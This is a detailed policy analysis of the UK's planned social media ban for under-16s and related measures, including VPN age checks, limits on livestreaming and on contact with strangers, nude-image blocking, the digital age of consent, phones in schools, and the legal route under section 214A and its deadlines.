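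Some of the children who now type in a false birthday will give up when that stops working, and others will look for another way to open an account. Nobody knows how many will do each. Most children haven't needed a VPN to open an account until now, so VPNs may not remain the minor method they were in the 2026 figures.

Ofcom acknowledges that no method is "completely robust against circumvention by children", and Dawes compared the ban to alcohol laws, which have not ended underage drinking. Ministers used the same comparison to argue that the ban would change norms. That argument still works if some children evade the ban, but not if half of a class keep their accounts.

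### The case for an age limit on VPNs

A VPN can weaken age checks by making a child appear to be outside Britain. If a platform applies British rules only to people who seem to be in Britain, that child may never face a check, however accurate it is. The four methods test a document, a bank record or a face, and none of them tests where a connection comes from.

The consultation paper therefore asked whether everyone should have to pass an age check to use a VPN. The House of Lords had separately voted for an age limit. Supporters could argue that it makes little sense to spend millions on age checks that any child who can install an app can avoid with a VPN. Regulating VPN providers would also take some of the burden off parents, many of whom don't know what a VPN is or whether there is one on the family computer.

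In the full survey, 34% of respondents said the government's first step to reduce circumvention should be to restrict children's access to VPNs, while 38% chose more education for children. Ministers cited this result in support of their decision, but a gap of four percentage points in an open survey is weak evidence. Because respondents were choosing a first priority, those who chose education may also have wanted an age limit.

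### The case against

Organisations with different interests opposed the idea. The NSPCC, which wants stricter rules for platforms and has no commercial interest in VPNs, said that VPNs help children protect their personal information and that a ban would remove this protection "without making children meaningfully safer". techUK thought that children should not be put off using legitimate security tools that are not the source of the harm. Kape Technologies, a VPN company, warned of high costs, a loss of privacy for millions of adults and "new security vulnerabilities". Kape is the least impartial of the three because it would have had to pay for the checks.

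Age checks raise a bigger privacy problem for VPNs than for social media, because many people use a VPN to stop companies knowing who or where they are, and an age check would make them give up some of that privacy first. Respondents were particularly concerned about LGBT+ young people and people experiencing domestic abuse. Some children also use VPNs for online lessons. Polling by Childnet, an online safety charity, found that children who have a VPN most often use it to protect their privacy rather than to get round rules.

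An age limit on VPNs might also fail to achieve its purpose. Reputable VPN companies would probably comply, which would give children a reason to switch to providers that ignored British law. These may be less careful with their users' data, so a 13-year-old determined to reach TikTok could still get there, but with a less trustworthy company handling all their traffic.

### What the government decided instead

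In its full response in July, the UK government wrote, "We will not ban or age-gate VPNs." It put most of the responsibility on platforms, which will have to take robust steps to prevent, detect and respond to circumvention by under-16s. It asked Ofcom to research what more platforms could do, including how to detect VPN traffic. It called on VPN providers to make their products safer and harder for children to get without a parent's consent. Parents will get guidance on how to check for a VPN at home, how it could affect their children's protections and how to talk about it.

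Only the duty on platforms will have legal force. VPN companies face a request, and the government has not said what it will do if they ignore it. Platforms are still the better target, because a social network may have good evidence of where a user lives, such as years of activity or the people the user talks to, even when the connection appears to come from another country. A VPN provider knows much less about its customers, and many people choose one for that reason. The government admits that detecting VPN use is technically difficult, so platforms will make mistakes, some of which will affect adults who are really abroad.

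The decision was reasonable on the evidence ministers had, but that evidence predates the ban. Alongside Ofcom's report on evasion, the government has promised its own update within a year of the ban's start, and further action if circumvention becomes "a significant problem" that companies are not dealing with. It has not said how much circumvention would count as significant. To judge that, officials will need to know how many children were using VPNs before March 2027, and why, so that they can distinguish VPN use prompted by the ban from use that already existed.

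## What happened to the other options?

Ministers adopted some of the consultation paper's other options, which drew less attention than the ban, chatbots and VPNs. Under-16s will lose livestreaming and contact with strangers on games and other services that stay open to them, and schools in England now have a legal duty to follow guidance on phone-free days. So far, ministers have only promised a law to block nude images on children's phones. They took no action on location sharing or disappearing messages, and they put off any change to the digital age of consent.

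### Livestreaming and contact with strangers

According to the UK government's progress statement, 71% of respondents to the full survey wanted an age limit on talking to strangers. In the open parents' survey, 93% were concerned about strangers contacting their children.

In June ministers decided that under-16s should not be able to create livestreams or communicate with strangers on services such as games. For 16 and 17-year-olds, both functions will be off by default on social media and other services. TikTok already lets only adults host livestreams, and the Online Safety Act already requires some services with a high risk of grooming to switch off contact between children and strangers by default. The new rule will replace these separate protections with one age limit on the services where ministers think the risk is greatest.

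Ministers defined both functions fairly narrowly. "Creating livestreams" means broadcasting one-way video to one or more people in or near real time. A 13-year-old can therefore still watch someone else's stream, and a video call with a grandparent should not count because both sides take part. "Communicating with strangers" covers ways for unknown users to contact and talk to a child. The government says this will not stop children from playing multiplayer games.

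Children can still play multiplayer games under the rule, because a game can match them with other players without letting them chat. Ofcom research cited by the UK government found that 72% of children aged 8 to 17 play games online. Of those players, more than half at least sometimes play with people they have only met online, and nearly all (96%) play with friends or family, which the rule should not affect. The rule will most affect children who like team games in which strangers plan their moves by voice.

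Deciding when someone stops being a stranger will be harder. A 14-year-old may have played with the same teammate every evening for a year without meeting them in person. If accepting a friend request makes that person "known", an adult who wants to groom a child needs only to persuade the child to accept one. If it doesn't, services will need some other proof, such as a parent's approval, and children may lose touch with real friends if a parent never gets round to approving them. Ministers have not said which test they will use.

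The government cited research from four sources on how offenders reach children through these functions.

| Research | Year | Who it covered | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSPCC survey | 2018 | 40,000 children aged 7 to 16 | 24% had livestreamed, and 6% of those had received a request to remove or change their clothes |
| Internet Watch Foundation | 2018 | More than 2,000 cases | Offenders had apparently groomed or coerced children into livestreaming illegal content |
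| NSPCC research on grooming | 2020 | Online abuse during the pandemic | Offenders approached children through voice and text chat in multiplayer games |
| Protect Children | 2024 | People who had viewed child sexual abuse material and sought contact with a child | 41% had first done so through an online game |

The first NSPCC survey is the only one of the four that indicates how common the problem was. Its percentages imply that about 580 of the 40,000 children, or 1.4%, had received such a request while livestreaming. That is a small share but would be a very large number of children nationally. The survey is eight years old, and children now use different apps. The 41% figure describes offenders, so it does not show how likely a child is to meet one in a game.

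Even so, this evidence supports the decision more directly than the mental health evidence supports the ban, because it identifies the particular functions that offenders use. The rule also restricts children less than the ban does, since they can still use the rest of the game.

Adults may have to prove their age before they can talk to strangers in a game. The government has promised to exempt types of service where the risks do not arise.

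### Location sharing and disappearing messages

Ministers also considered age limits for these two functions but rejected them in June. The UK government reported that 62% of young people who responded would feel safer if companies restricted the riskiest features. That question covered several features together, so the figure does not show how many young people wanted to lose location sharing.

Both functions have ordinary uses. Parents use location sharing to check that a child has reached school, and some children get more freedom because of it. Disappearing messages let friends chat without leaving a permanent record, much as they would in person. But the UK government noted in the consultation paper that location sharing can help someone stalk or control a child. Disappearing messages are harder to report, which helps a bully or an adult pressuring a child.

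The government gave two reasons for leaving both functions alone. It thought its other measures would deal with the main risks, because under-16s would be off social media, strangers would be unable to contact them elsewhere, and their phones would block nude images. It also wanted to avoid making adults prove their age when this might be unnecessary. An age limit on disappearing messages would probably have meant age checks on WhatsApp, which most people in Britain use.

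The second reason is stronger than the first. Snapchat, which is known for both functions, will close to under-16s, but children can still send disappearing messages on WhatsApp. Blocking strangers does not stop a classmate from sending cruel messages that vanish, or a boyfriend from insisting on knowing where a girl is. The argument also relied on phones blocking nude images. Ministers had demanded this only a week earlier, and companies had not yet agreed to provide it.

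Some older rules still apply. Ofcom expects services with a medium or high risk of grooming to prevent children from sharing their location, and the data protection regulator's code for children's services calls for high privacy settings by default. The government says it will keep both functions under review.

### Nude images

In the full survey, 79% of respondents wanted an age limit on sending nude images or videos. It is already a crime to make, possess or share an indecent image of a child, even if the child took the picture. The consultation paper therefore focused on what companies should do. Many platforms had software that recognised nudity, but often used it to blur a picture or warn the user, who could then carry on.

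Before they consulted the public, ministers had already decided that they wanted to make Britain the first country where children could not take, share or view nude images online. Lisa Nandy, who became responsible for online safety as Secretary of State for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, told MPs in a statement recorded in Hansard that this aim came from a plan on violence against women and girls that the government published in December 2025.

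On 8 June 2026, 13 days after the consultation closed, Starmer gave companies three months to block nude images on children's phones and tablets. The government aimed the demand at Apple and Google, whose operating systems run most British smartphones. It threatened legislation and fines if they failed, and said it would explore criminal liability for their bosses as a last resort, according to Stanciuc's *UK will force Apple and Google to block nude images for kids* (2026).

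Unlike rules for each app, a block built into the phone can work in every app the child installs, including one whose owner ignores British law. It could also help prevent sexual extortion, in which an offender persuades a child to send a nude picture and then threatens to publish it. If the phone blocks the child from taking or sending the picture, the offender has less to threaten with. He could still make a fake nude from an ordinary photo, a problem the government is addressing through separate offences.

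#### What Apple and Google offered

Nandy told MPs on 8 September that the companies had made "significant commitments". Both had developed changes to their operating systems that would make it harder for children to share nude images, and had made progress towards blocking such images instead of blurring them. Earlier in the year, Apple had also introduced age checks in its operating system and tighter controls to stop children from sending or receiving nude images in its iMessage and FaceTime apps.

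She thought these offers did "not meet the scale of this crisis". Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg, reports that neither company blocked the taking or sending of nude images across the whole device. If iMessage stopped a child from sending a nude picture, the child could still take one with the camera and send it through another company's app.

AppleInsider's *UK repeats demands for child safety features that Apple already made* (2026) argued that Apple deserved more credit because its child-protection tools were already robust and would expand with iOS 27, the next version of the iPhone's software. That is fair for Apple's own apps, but it does not address Nandy's complaint about the rest of the phone.

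#### The promised law

Nandy therefore promised primary legislation, meaning a new Act of Parliament, to make large technology companies build the protection into their devices. She also said the government would require apps that children use to stop them from seeing or sharing nudity, and would look at what legislation this needed. The next day the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws* (2026) set out three principles for the law on devices:

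- Nobody under 18 should be able to take, view or send a nude image with any part of the device, including the camera and other companies' apps.
- The filter should be on from the start, so that parents do not have to do anything.
- The only way to switch it off should be for an adult to pass a robust age check.

The third principle would affect far more people than the first, because every adult who wanted to take an intimate photo, or look at one on a phone, would have to prove their age. Burnham described it as making companies prove that a user is an adult, but in practice the user would have to supply the proof.

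Nandy gave no date for the promised bill, saying only that it would come "as soon as we can". She said ministers would reconsider whether they needed it if the companies produced a solution in the meantime. That gives Apple and Google a reason to keep working on one, but it also means the government may never legislate. No bill seems to have been introduced by early December 2026.

Ministers are in a hurry because reports of children being sexually extorted have risen sharply. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport cites figures from the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse images. The charity's Report Remove service, which lets children report pictures of themselves, received 19 reports of sexual extortion in 2022 and 394 in 2025. Some of the rise may be because more children know about the service, but a twentyfold increase probably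 also reflects more extortion.

The charity also said that 91% of its 2024 reports of online child sexual abuse contained images that children had made themselves, including pictures an offender had tricked or forced them into taking. Nandy told MPs that the 91% was a share of images, and Hansard attaches a correction to that passage. Either way, the figure supports a block on the camera, because many of these images originate on a child's own device.

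#### Encryption and privacy

Stanciuc reports that privacy experts object to the plan because it means scanning on the device. To block a nude picture, software has to examine every picture the child takes, receives or opens. End-to-end encryption would not prevent this, because the software would scan the picture before the sender's phone encrypts it or after the recipient's phone decrypts it.

The UK government had anticipated this in the consultation paper, which said that software could detect nudity before a message was sent, without giving the company access to the message's contents. This is a good answer if the result never leaves the phone. None of the three principles requires the phone to report anything to the company or the police, and a filter that only blocks a picture is much less intrusive than one that reports the phone's owner.

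The objection is stronger as a worry about the future. Once every phone contains software that checks pictures, a later government could require it to look for other material or to report what it finds. Ministers could reduce that risk by requiring in the bill that results stay on the device, but they have not yet said whether they will.

A more everyday problem is that a filter may wrongly block a teenager who wants to photograph a rash for a doctor or look up a Renaissance painting for homework. If nobody under 18 can switch the filter off, it would need to recognise such cases, or the law would need exceptions for them. The published principles contain no exceptions.

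### The digital age of consent

The digital age of consent applies only to permission to use personal data, and only where a company relies on consent as its legal ground. People often confuse it with a minimum age for using the internet, probably because the name sounds like one.

Suppose a 14-year-old signs up to a video app. The company needs some of her data to run the account and show her videos, and it can usually use that data on the ground that she asked for the service. It may also want to build a profile of her interests to sell targeted adverts. The UK government says consent is usually the most appropriate ground for optional extras like this. At present she can consent herself because she is over 13. If the age at which children can consent to the use of their data rose to 16, the company would have to make reasonable efforts to ask a parent, for example by email or through a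 registered credit card. If the parent refused, she would keep the account without the targeted adverts.

If the parent agreed, the company could use the child's data much as before, within the general rules of data protection law. Raising the age would therefore give parents a say over some uses of data without barring any child from a service.

The digital age of consent is 14 in Austria, Italy and Spain, 15 in France, and 16 in Germany and Ireland. According to research cited in the consultation paper, a higher age does not necessarily stop younger teenagers from using social networks.

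Data protection law can affect access indirectly, through its limits on the use of children's data. The Information Commissioner's Office has acted against platforms that set a minimum age and then let younger children in, because they had no legal basis for using those children's data. It fined one large service more than £14 million.

The UK government reported in its full response that 54% of respondents to the full survey wanted to raise the age to 16 and 12% wanted to keep it at 13. The 54% may not even accurately measure what respondents wanted, because some of them thought a higher age would restrict access or make children get a parent's permission to go online. Some of those who chose 16 were probably expressing support for a ban.

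There is a case for raising the age of digital consent in its own right. Children come to understand gradually how companies track and profile them, and research cited in the consultation paper found no clear change at 13 that would justify the present limit. But parents who receive constant requests for consent may approve them without reading them. Parents who are less confident online may not respond, and their children could lose access to useful services, such as educational apps that rely on consent.

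Advertisers opposed the change too. Writing for IAB UK, a trade body for digital advertising, Coogan Jobes (2026) said in *Government confirms further online safety measures for young people* that a higher age would not directly address online harms and could have unintended consequences for websites that depend on adverts. IAB UK's members profit from targeted advertising, so they had an obvious reason to object, but they were right that the change would not directly protect children from grooming or harmful posts.

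In July the government postponed the decision. It remains open to raising the age for some or all services, but first wants to see what the ban and the other restrictions achieve. Ministers argued that children's data would already be better protected on social media, because under-16s would be off the platforms and 16- and 17-year-olds would start without personalised feeds.

Postponement makes sense for social media, where a higher digital age of consent would add little to a ban. But a 13-year-old will still be able to agree to advertising profiles in games, shops and other apps that stay open to children, and these apps may matter more once the big platforms are closed to them. The government could raise the age for those services and exempt education and health, which would also avoid some of the problems respondents raised.

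### Phones in schools

Schools already had guidance from the Department for Education on keeping phones out of the school day. The government consulted on making this guidance statutory, so that schools would have a legal duty to follow it unless they had good reason not to. Three-quarters of respondents to the full survey agreed, though many of them seem to work in schools.

The guidance became statutory on 29 June 2026, and the government expected schools to follow it from September. Ministers appear to have announced this before they had the consultation's results. The government describes a May survey of teachers as taking place after the announcement, and the consultation did not close until 26 May.

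Pupils should now have no access to their phones during the school day, including at breaks and lunchtime. Head teachers choose how to achieve this. Some schools use lockers or collect phones in the morning, so pupils still have them for the journey home. Respondents most often supported an exemption for travel (53%), followed by medical needs (52%). Schools can make exceptions for pupils with medical conditions, disabilities or special educational needs, such as a child who uses a phone to monitor a health condition. Ofsted, the schools inspectorate, will check the policy at every inspection.

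The change is smaller than it sounds because nearly every school already limited phones. The Children's Commissioner had found such policies in 99.8% of primary schools and 90% of secondary schools. But enforcement was weak. In 2025, 58% of secondary pupils said that people used devices when they weren't supposed to in at least some lessons.

The government cites as early progress a fall in the share of teachers reporting unauthorised phone use, from 38% in 2024 to 24% in May 2026. The legal duty did not exist in May, so it cannot have caused the fall, although stronger guidance and the announcement may have helped. Schools that collect phones or lock them in pouches also report less disruption than those that only require pupils to keep them out of sight. This suggests that strict rules work better, but schools that manage to collect every phone may be better at keeping order generally.

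Ministers also expect less cyberbullying, and cite a poll in which 40% of teachers named this as a key benefit. Yondr, which sells lockable phone pouches, commissioned the poll. A phone-free school day can stop pupils from filming each other in the corridor, but they can still bully each other online at night.

### Guidance for parents

Parents wanted help as well as rules. In the full survey, 84% of respondents agreed that parents should have control over their children's online experiences. In the children's survey, 55% agreed to some extent that parents should control which services children use.

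Ofcom research cited in the consultation paper found that 93% of parents of children aged 3 to 17 knew of at least one technical parental control, and about 76% used one. The government had asked whether making these controls more consistent across services would help. In July it decided to review them after the ban starts, because parents will no longer need controls for platforms their children cannot use. This order is reasonable, but parents of children who play online games still have to navigate a different set of menus for each service.

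For now the government is relying mainly on guidance. The Department for Education published guidance on screen time for under-fives in March 2026 and promised guidance for ages 5 to 16 in the autumn, which an independent expert group is helping to write. The government said it would take account of what children do on screens and in what circumstances, as well as for how long. That fits the expert panel's finding that there is little evidence of harm beginning at a particular number of hours.

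The government will also expand its Kids Online Safety Hub, a website with advice for families, and aims to double its spending on media literacy campaigns. Some of the advice may need to cover parents' own internet use, since 47% of respondents to the parents' survey said they occasionally felt out of control of the time they spent online.

### A child's data after death

Ministers had also promised in February to make companies preserve a child's data after the child's death. The data can show a family or a coroner what the child had been seeing and who had been in touch with them. Without a duty to keep the data, a company might delete it before anyone asks for it.

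The consultation paper has no question on this, and neither the progress statement nor the full response mentions it, so bereaved parents cannot learn from either document whether companies now have this duty. Ministers had always planned to make the change through a bill already before Parliament, whatever the consultation found. But in February they presented it as part of the same plan to protect children online.

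## By what legal route do the decisions become rules, and how far has it got?

The decisions of June and July 2026 are not yet law. In April Parliament gave ministers the power to carry out most of them through regulations, and ministers promised to put the first set before Parliament by the end of the year. No draft seems to have reached Parliament by 5 December.

### Three months between the two Houses

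The power came out of a dispute between the House of Lords and the House of Commons over the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill. The law firm Wiggin, in *Social Media for Under 16s*, remarked that a bill about breakfast clubs, school uniforms and attendance might seem an odd place to change online safety law. The bill had the advantage of already being before Parliament. A bill normally becomes law only when both Houses agree on the same text, so it goes back and forth until they do, a process called ping-pong.

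| Date | House | What happened | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 January | Lords | Added a minimum age of 16 for social media | 261 to 150 |
| 9 March | Commons | Rejected it and backed a power for ministers | – |
| 25 March | Lords | Voted for the ban again | 266 to 141 |
| 20 April | Lords | Gave up the outright ban, but tried to make ministers restrict under-16s | – |
| 22 April | Commons | Rejected the Lords' new version | 260 to 161 |
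| 27 April | Both | The government offered a duty to act with a deadline, then shortened the deadline | – |
| 29 April | – | The bill became law | – |

Lord Nash, a former Conservative minister, proposed the minimum age. Conservatives cast 170 of the 261 votes for it in January, according to UK Parliament's *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill* (2026). Peers also voted for age checks on VPNs.

Ministers wanted to consult the public before fixing an age, so they asked for a power to impose restrictions later. In its written statement of 2 March, the UK government said the power would let it ban children of certain ages from social media, limit harmful or addictive features, raise the digital age of consent and restrict children's use of VPNs. A week later MPs voted down Nash's proposed ban and backed the power, as Sky News' *MPs vote down social media ban for under-16s* (2026) reported.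 Nash promised to try again to get the ban passed.

He succeeded on 25 March, by a larger majority than in January. A jury in Los Angeles had just found that Google and Meta designed addictive products that harmed a 20-year-old's mental health, according to The Independent's *House of Lords backs UK social media ban for under-16s* (2026).

By late April the government and peers were much closer. The government had offered to report to Parliament on its progress within six months. Peers thought this was not enough, but they stopped insisting on the ban itself and tried to amend the government's power instead, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Children’s Wellbeing and Schools Bill*. Their version would have required ministers either to keep under-16s off user-to-user services or to limit particular features for them. When MPs debated this on 22 April, one accused the government of "kicking the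 can down the road", in an exchange reproduced by Westminster Brief. The minister replied that the consultation was much wider than the amendments and would let the government act swiftly.

After that, the Houses still disagreed about whether and how soon ministers would have to act, and whether the Act should name the age of 16.

### What peers won on 27 April

The government conceded the first point by changing "may" to "must" in the text, so that the Secretary of State is required to act after the consultation.

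The deadline took longer to settle. Baroness Smith, an education minister, asked peers that afternoon to treat the timetable as 24 months at most, calling it "a ceiling, not a target". Parallel Parliament's *Children’s Wellbeing and Schools Bill Debate* (2026) shows that her proposal also allowed a 12-month extension in exceptional circumstances. Peers kept to their own amendments. A few hours later Olivia Bailey, another education minister, brought a shorter timetable to the Commons, with three months for a progress statement, 12 more for the first regulations and a possible six-month extension.

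That still came to 21 months. Munira Wilson, the Liberal Democrat spokesperson, welcomed the change from what she counted as three years, but asked why ministers needed so long after a consultation they had described as short and sharp. She said Nash's version allowed eight months. An amendment from Baroness Kidron, founder of the 5Rights Foundation, also allowed eight months, with the rules to take effect within a year. Bailey had already told MPs that the government intended to move faster than the timetable required and put regulations before Parliament by the end of 2026, according to the Commons record in Parallel Parliament's *Children’s Wellbeing and Schools Bill Debate* (2026).

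Ministers still refused to write a minimum age of 16 for social media into the bill. Smith told peers that doing so would pre-empt a consultation that had already received more than 55,000 responses. She also argued that some restrictions might suit people over 16. Her first argument was fair while the consultation was open. The second was weaker, because Parliament could have set the minimum age and still given ministers a power to protect older teenagers.

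She had a more technical reason for keeping the word "addiction" out of the Act. Addiction is a medical term, and social media addiction is not a recognised diagnosis. A company might have argued in court that ministers could not restrict a feature until they proved it was addictive in the medical sense. The Act therefore refers to features that "affect how much children use the service", which is easier to prove.

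The session of Parliament was about to end, and bills that the two Houses have not agreed by then usually lapse. This one became law two days later with the Commons timetable in it. Nash had failed to get a ban into the Act, but less than seven weeks later ministers chose the ban and the age he had proposed. In the negotiations over the bill, peers secured a legal duty to act, a deadline and the statutory guidance on phones in schools. Ministers promised to make any necessary changes to that guidance by September 2027, using the results of a survey on pupils' behaviour.

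### What section 214A allows

The *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026* put the new power into the Online Safety Act as section 214A. To protect children from a risk of harm, ministers may make regulations that require companies to prevent or restrict children's access to an internet service or to particular features of it. "Internet service" is much broader than "user-to-user service", so the power can cover games, VPNs and chatbots that answer only from their own model.

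The section lists several examples of restrictions that ministers could impose. They match the consultation's options closely.

| Option | What section 214A allows | What ministers decided |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum age for social media | Preventing access to a whole service | A ban for under-16s |
| Curfew | Limiting the times of day when children can use a service | Midnight to 6am by default at 16 and 17 |
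| Daily time limit | Limiting the time children spend on a service | Not adopted |
| Contact with strangers | Restricting unsolicited contact from unknown people | Blocked for under-16s, off by default at 16 and 17 |
| Livestreaming | Restricting live video and voice between strangers | Creating livestreams blocked for under-16s, off by default at 16 and 17 |
| Location sharing | Stopping strangers from finding out where a child is | Not adopted |

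Ministers could therefore change their minds about location sharing, daily limits or VPNs without asking Parliament for a new power. The list of examples does not include settings that a teenager can switch off, such as the curfew the government has chosen, but it is not exhaustive, and ministers may write exceptions into any restriction.

The regulations must specify an age, and they apply to children "of, or under" that age. To bar under-16s from social media, ministers will have to specify 15. The Online Safety Act treats everyone under 18 as a child, so ministers could specify an age as high as 17. They may also set one age for a ban and another for a restriction, so they can treat 15-year-olds and 17-year-olds differently.

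When ministers write the rules, they must consider how people use a particular kind of service, including what keeps children on it, and that the service may affect children of different ages differently. They must also have regard to the consultation responses. These duties do not require them to follow the majority of respondents or to choose the measure with the best evidence.

The Act says ministers "must" act after the consultation, but it leaves them to decide what provision is "appropriate". Bailey promised MPs that, whatever the outcome, the government would set some limit for under-16s, based on age or on functions, and that curfews would be in addition to this limit. That promise is not in the Act, so a minister who concluded that only a modest restriction was appropriate could probably have met the legal duty by imposing one.

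A separate section of the Act lets ministers raise the digital age of consent by regulations to any age up to 16, for all services or only some, and make rules on how companies verify it. They cannot lower it below 13. The Act does not require them to use this power and sets no deadline, so the government's decision in July to postpone the question does not breach a legal duty.

### The deadlines

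The Act's deadlines are later than the government's own. The table assumes that the progress statement of 15 June 2026 was the one the Act requires.

| Step | Latest date under the Act | Government's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Progress statement | 28 July 2026 | Published on 15 June 2026 |
| First draft regulations before Parliament | 14 June 2027 | By the end of 2026 |
| If ministers miss that date, an explanation to Parliament | None given | – |
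| First draft regulations after an explanation | Six months after the explanation | – |
| Rules in force | None given | Spring 2027 |

The 21-month deadline is somewhat flexible, although Orrick describes it as hard. The last six months begin only when a minister explains the delay to Parliament, and the Act does not state when that explanation is due. In practice, a government that had missed the date would find it hard to put off the explanation for long.

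The deadlines also apply only to the first regulations. Ministers could meet them with a draft that covered livestreaming alone and leave the ban for later. They need only put a draft before Parliament by the deadline, so they could start the ban well afterwards without breaching the Act. The government's spring 2027 date is a political promise, which the law does not enforce.

### A vote without amendments

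Regulations under section 214A become law only if both Houses of Parliament approve them. A minister presents a draft, which each House debates and votes on. The Commons debate usually lasts no more than 90 minutes.

Neither House can amend the draft regulations. An MP who wants TikTok closed to under-16s but YouTube kept open for exam revision will have to accept or reject the regulations as a whole, as will a peer who wants mental health forums exempted. In April peers changed the bill by repeatedly sending it back with different wording until the government changed its position. They will not be able to do that with the regulations, which will contain the details that matter most to families and companies.

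The Commons can eventually override the Lords on most bills but not on regulations, so the Lords can veto regulations. Peers very rarely do so, because an unelected House that blocks a government's rules risks a dispute over its own powers. They are especially unlikely to use the veto here because they have twice voted for a ban.

MPs and peers can still influence the rules before the vote. If ministers publish the draft early, critics can ask for changes, and ministers can withdraw the draft and replace it with a revised one. If the ban, the limits on livestreaming and the chatbot rules come in separate sets of regulations rather than one, Parliament could vote on each set separately and reject one measure while keeping the rest.

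This is still closer scrutiny than Parliament gives to Ofcom's codes of practice. On 16 November Ian Murray, the minister for online safety, put amendments to four of the codes and one new code before Parliament. Unless either House objects within 40 days, Ofcom must then issue the codes without a parliamentary vote, and they come into force 21 days later. In *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice*, Murray (2026) says that one amendment covers services that already have to prevent strangers from contacting children but do not apply the protection to every user. These services should use highly effective age assurance to find the accounts that need it. This protection could begin in early 2027, before any rules under section 214A.

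### Has Parliament handed over too much?

The constitutional objection to section 214A is that Parliament handed the main decision to the government before anyone knew what it would be. MPs and peers approved the power while the consultation was still open. The section does not mention social media or the age of 16. It would equally have allowed a daily time limit, and it would allow a future government to keep under-18s off a news site if it could point to a risk of harm. The power was created because of the consultation, but it has no expiry date.

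Other parts of the section widen it further. Regulations can give another body functions that involve discretion, and can refer to technical standards "as published from time to time", so a rule could become stricter when someone updates a standard, without another vote in Parliament. Ministers can also amend or repeal Acts, including those of the Scottish and Welsh parliaments and Northern Ireland's legislation, if the change is a consequence of the new rules. The chatbot power in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* drew a similar complaint. The law firm Reed Smith warned companies in its briefing *UK government gains a faster route to regulation on online safety* that far-reaching requirements could now come without a new Act.

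Ministers can use the power only to protect children from harm. They cannot use it to bar adults from a service, although adults may have to prove their age. The power to change other Acts covers only consequential changes, such as adjusting a definition, and not new policy. A court can strike down regulations that go beyond these limits, which it cannot do to an Act of Parliament.

In its March statement, the government defended the power as faster than "waiting years for new primary legislation". Its promise on nude images supports this argument. Ministers need a new Act to make phones block such images, and three months after promising one they had not introduced a bill. Regulations are also easier to correct. If children move from Snapchat to a new app that the definition misses, ministers can add it with one vote in each House.

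But in April ministers could have accepted a power limited to social media, games and chatbots, or one that expired after a few years unless Parliament renewed it. Either would have let them introduce the measures they have since announced just as quickly. The need for speed justifies using regulations, but it doesn't explain why the power had to cover every service on the internet indefinitely.

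Setting the age in regulations also makes it easier to change. If Nash had won, a government would have had to pass an Act to lower or abolish the minimum age. Under regulations, a later minister can change it within weeks, with the approval of both Houses. People who expect the evidence to improve may welcome this, but it is a weakness for parents who hope the ban will set a lasting norm.

### Ofcom's powers to enforce the rules

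Regulations under section 214A must state which requirements are enforceable, because the section itself does not make anyone liable to a fine. Ofcom can then use its existing powers to fine companies or ask a court to block a service. Ofcom must also provide research and advice when ministers ask for it, and publish the advice, as it did with its October assessment of age checks.

Britain's maximum fine is 10% of worldwide revenue, which for a large company is much more than Australia's maximum was when the British government announced its ban. Orrick gives the Australian maximum in June as A$49.5 million, or roughly £25 million. A company with worldwide revenue of £20 billion could be fined £2 billion in Britain, which would be much harder to treat as a cost of doing business than the Australian fine might be.

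So far Ofcom has come nowhere near its maximum, and the existing duties have had limited results. On 3 November Baroness Keeley, who chairs the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, said a recent Ofcom report on the first nine months of the Act's child safety duties had found no significant change in how much harmful content children encountered, according to the transcript of the committee's *The Online Safety Act* (2026). The ban should be easier to enforce than those duties in one respect, because a researcher can test in an afternoon whether a platform lets a 13-year-old open an account, while deciding whether it has protected children from harmful posts takes judgement.

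Supervising age checks on some of the world's largest services will add to Ofcom's costs while it continues its existing investigations. The Online Safety Act lets it charge larger online companies fees to cover its costs, so taxpayers need not pay. Ofcom still has to recruit people who understand the technology, and it won't know exactly which services it must supervise until the regulations are published.

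### New ministers and a promise due by 31 December

Starmer announced the ban but left office before carrying it out. By early September Andy Burnham was Prime Minister, and responsibility for online safety had moved from DSIT to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport under Lisa Nandy. The Act did not need to change, because it gives the power to "the Secretary of State", which in British law means any Secretary of State.

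Burnham had spoken in favour of restrictions in January, before Starmer did, which made him less likely to drop the policy when he became Prime Minister. Nandy told MPs on 8 September to expect the government to act "more quickly and more decisively from now on", according to Hansard. The new measures she announced that day concerned nude images. She described the officials who had been negotiating with Apple and Google since June as her department's, so the team had presumably moved with the policy. That should have limited the disruption, although any change of department takes some time.

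The official timetable has not changed since June, but ministers described it in two ways from the start. Hickey reported in *Keir Starmer announces forthcoming ban on social media for under-16s* (2026) that Starmer hoped the regulations would pass by Christmas and take effect early in 2027. The UK government promised only to put the first set before Parliament by the end of the year, with the changes to follow in spring. It repeated in July that the regulations would go to Parliament later in the year, according to *The UK Is Planning a Social Media Curfew for 16- and 17-Year-Olds* (2026). Further regulations are due within a year.

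Starmer's version will almost certainly not be met. There was no sign of a draft by 5 December, which left both Houses little time to receive, debate and approve one before their Christmas break. Ministers could still keep the official promise, but they had less than four weeks left. Until a draft appears, nobody outside government can check how it defines social media, which services it exempts or what happens to existing accounts.

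Ministers said nothing in November that suggested a delay. In a statement on 16 November, Murray referred to "our work to raise the age of social media for under-16s" but gave no date for it. The lack of a date may not be significant, since the statement was about other rules.

Some MPs pressed for a stricter ban. In early November, 37 Labour MPs sent Nandy five demands, which included tougher age checks, more accountability for platforms and safeguards for privacy (Peters, 2026, *Gower's MP wants social media firms made to prove the under-16 ban*). They said that ticking a box to confirm one's age should not be enough. Ofcom had reached the same conclusion a week earlier, but its view will bind platforms only once the regulations require proper checks. Parliament also scheduled a debate for 2 November on the petition against the ban.

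A short delay would not breach the Act, which gives ministers until June 2027, but it would make a spring start difficult. Even a draft in late December would leave platforms only about three months to prepare, and age checks built in a hurry are more likely to lock out 17-year-olds or let in 14-year-olds.

There is no confirmed legal challenge to the ban in the British courts, and companies will have little to contest until the regulations exist. They could then argue that the rules go beyond section 214A, for example by closing a service without good reason to think it puts children at risk, or that the rules restrict free expression more than human rights law allows. Reddit has already gone to court over the Australian ban. A company that won in Britain might get the regulations quashed or delayed, but section 214A would remain in force, and ministers could use it to make new ones.
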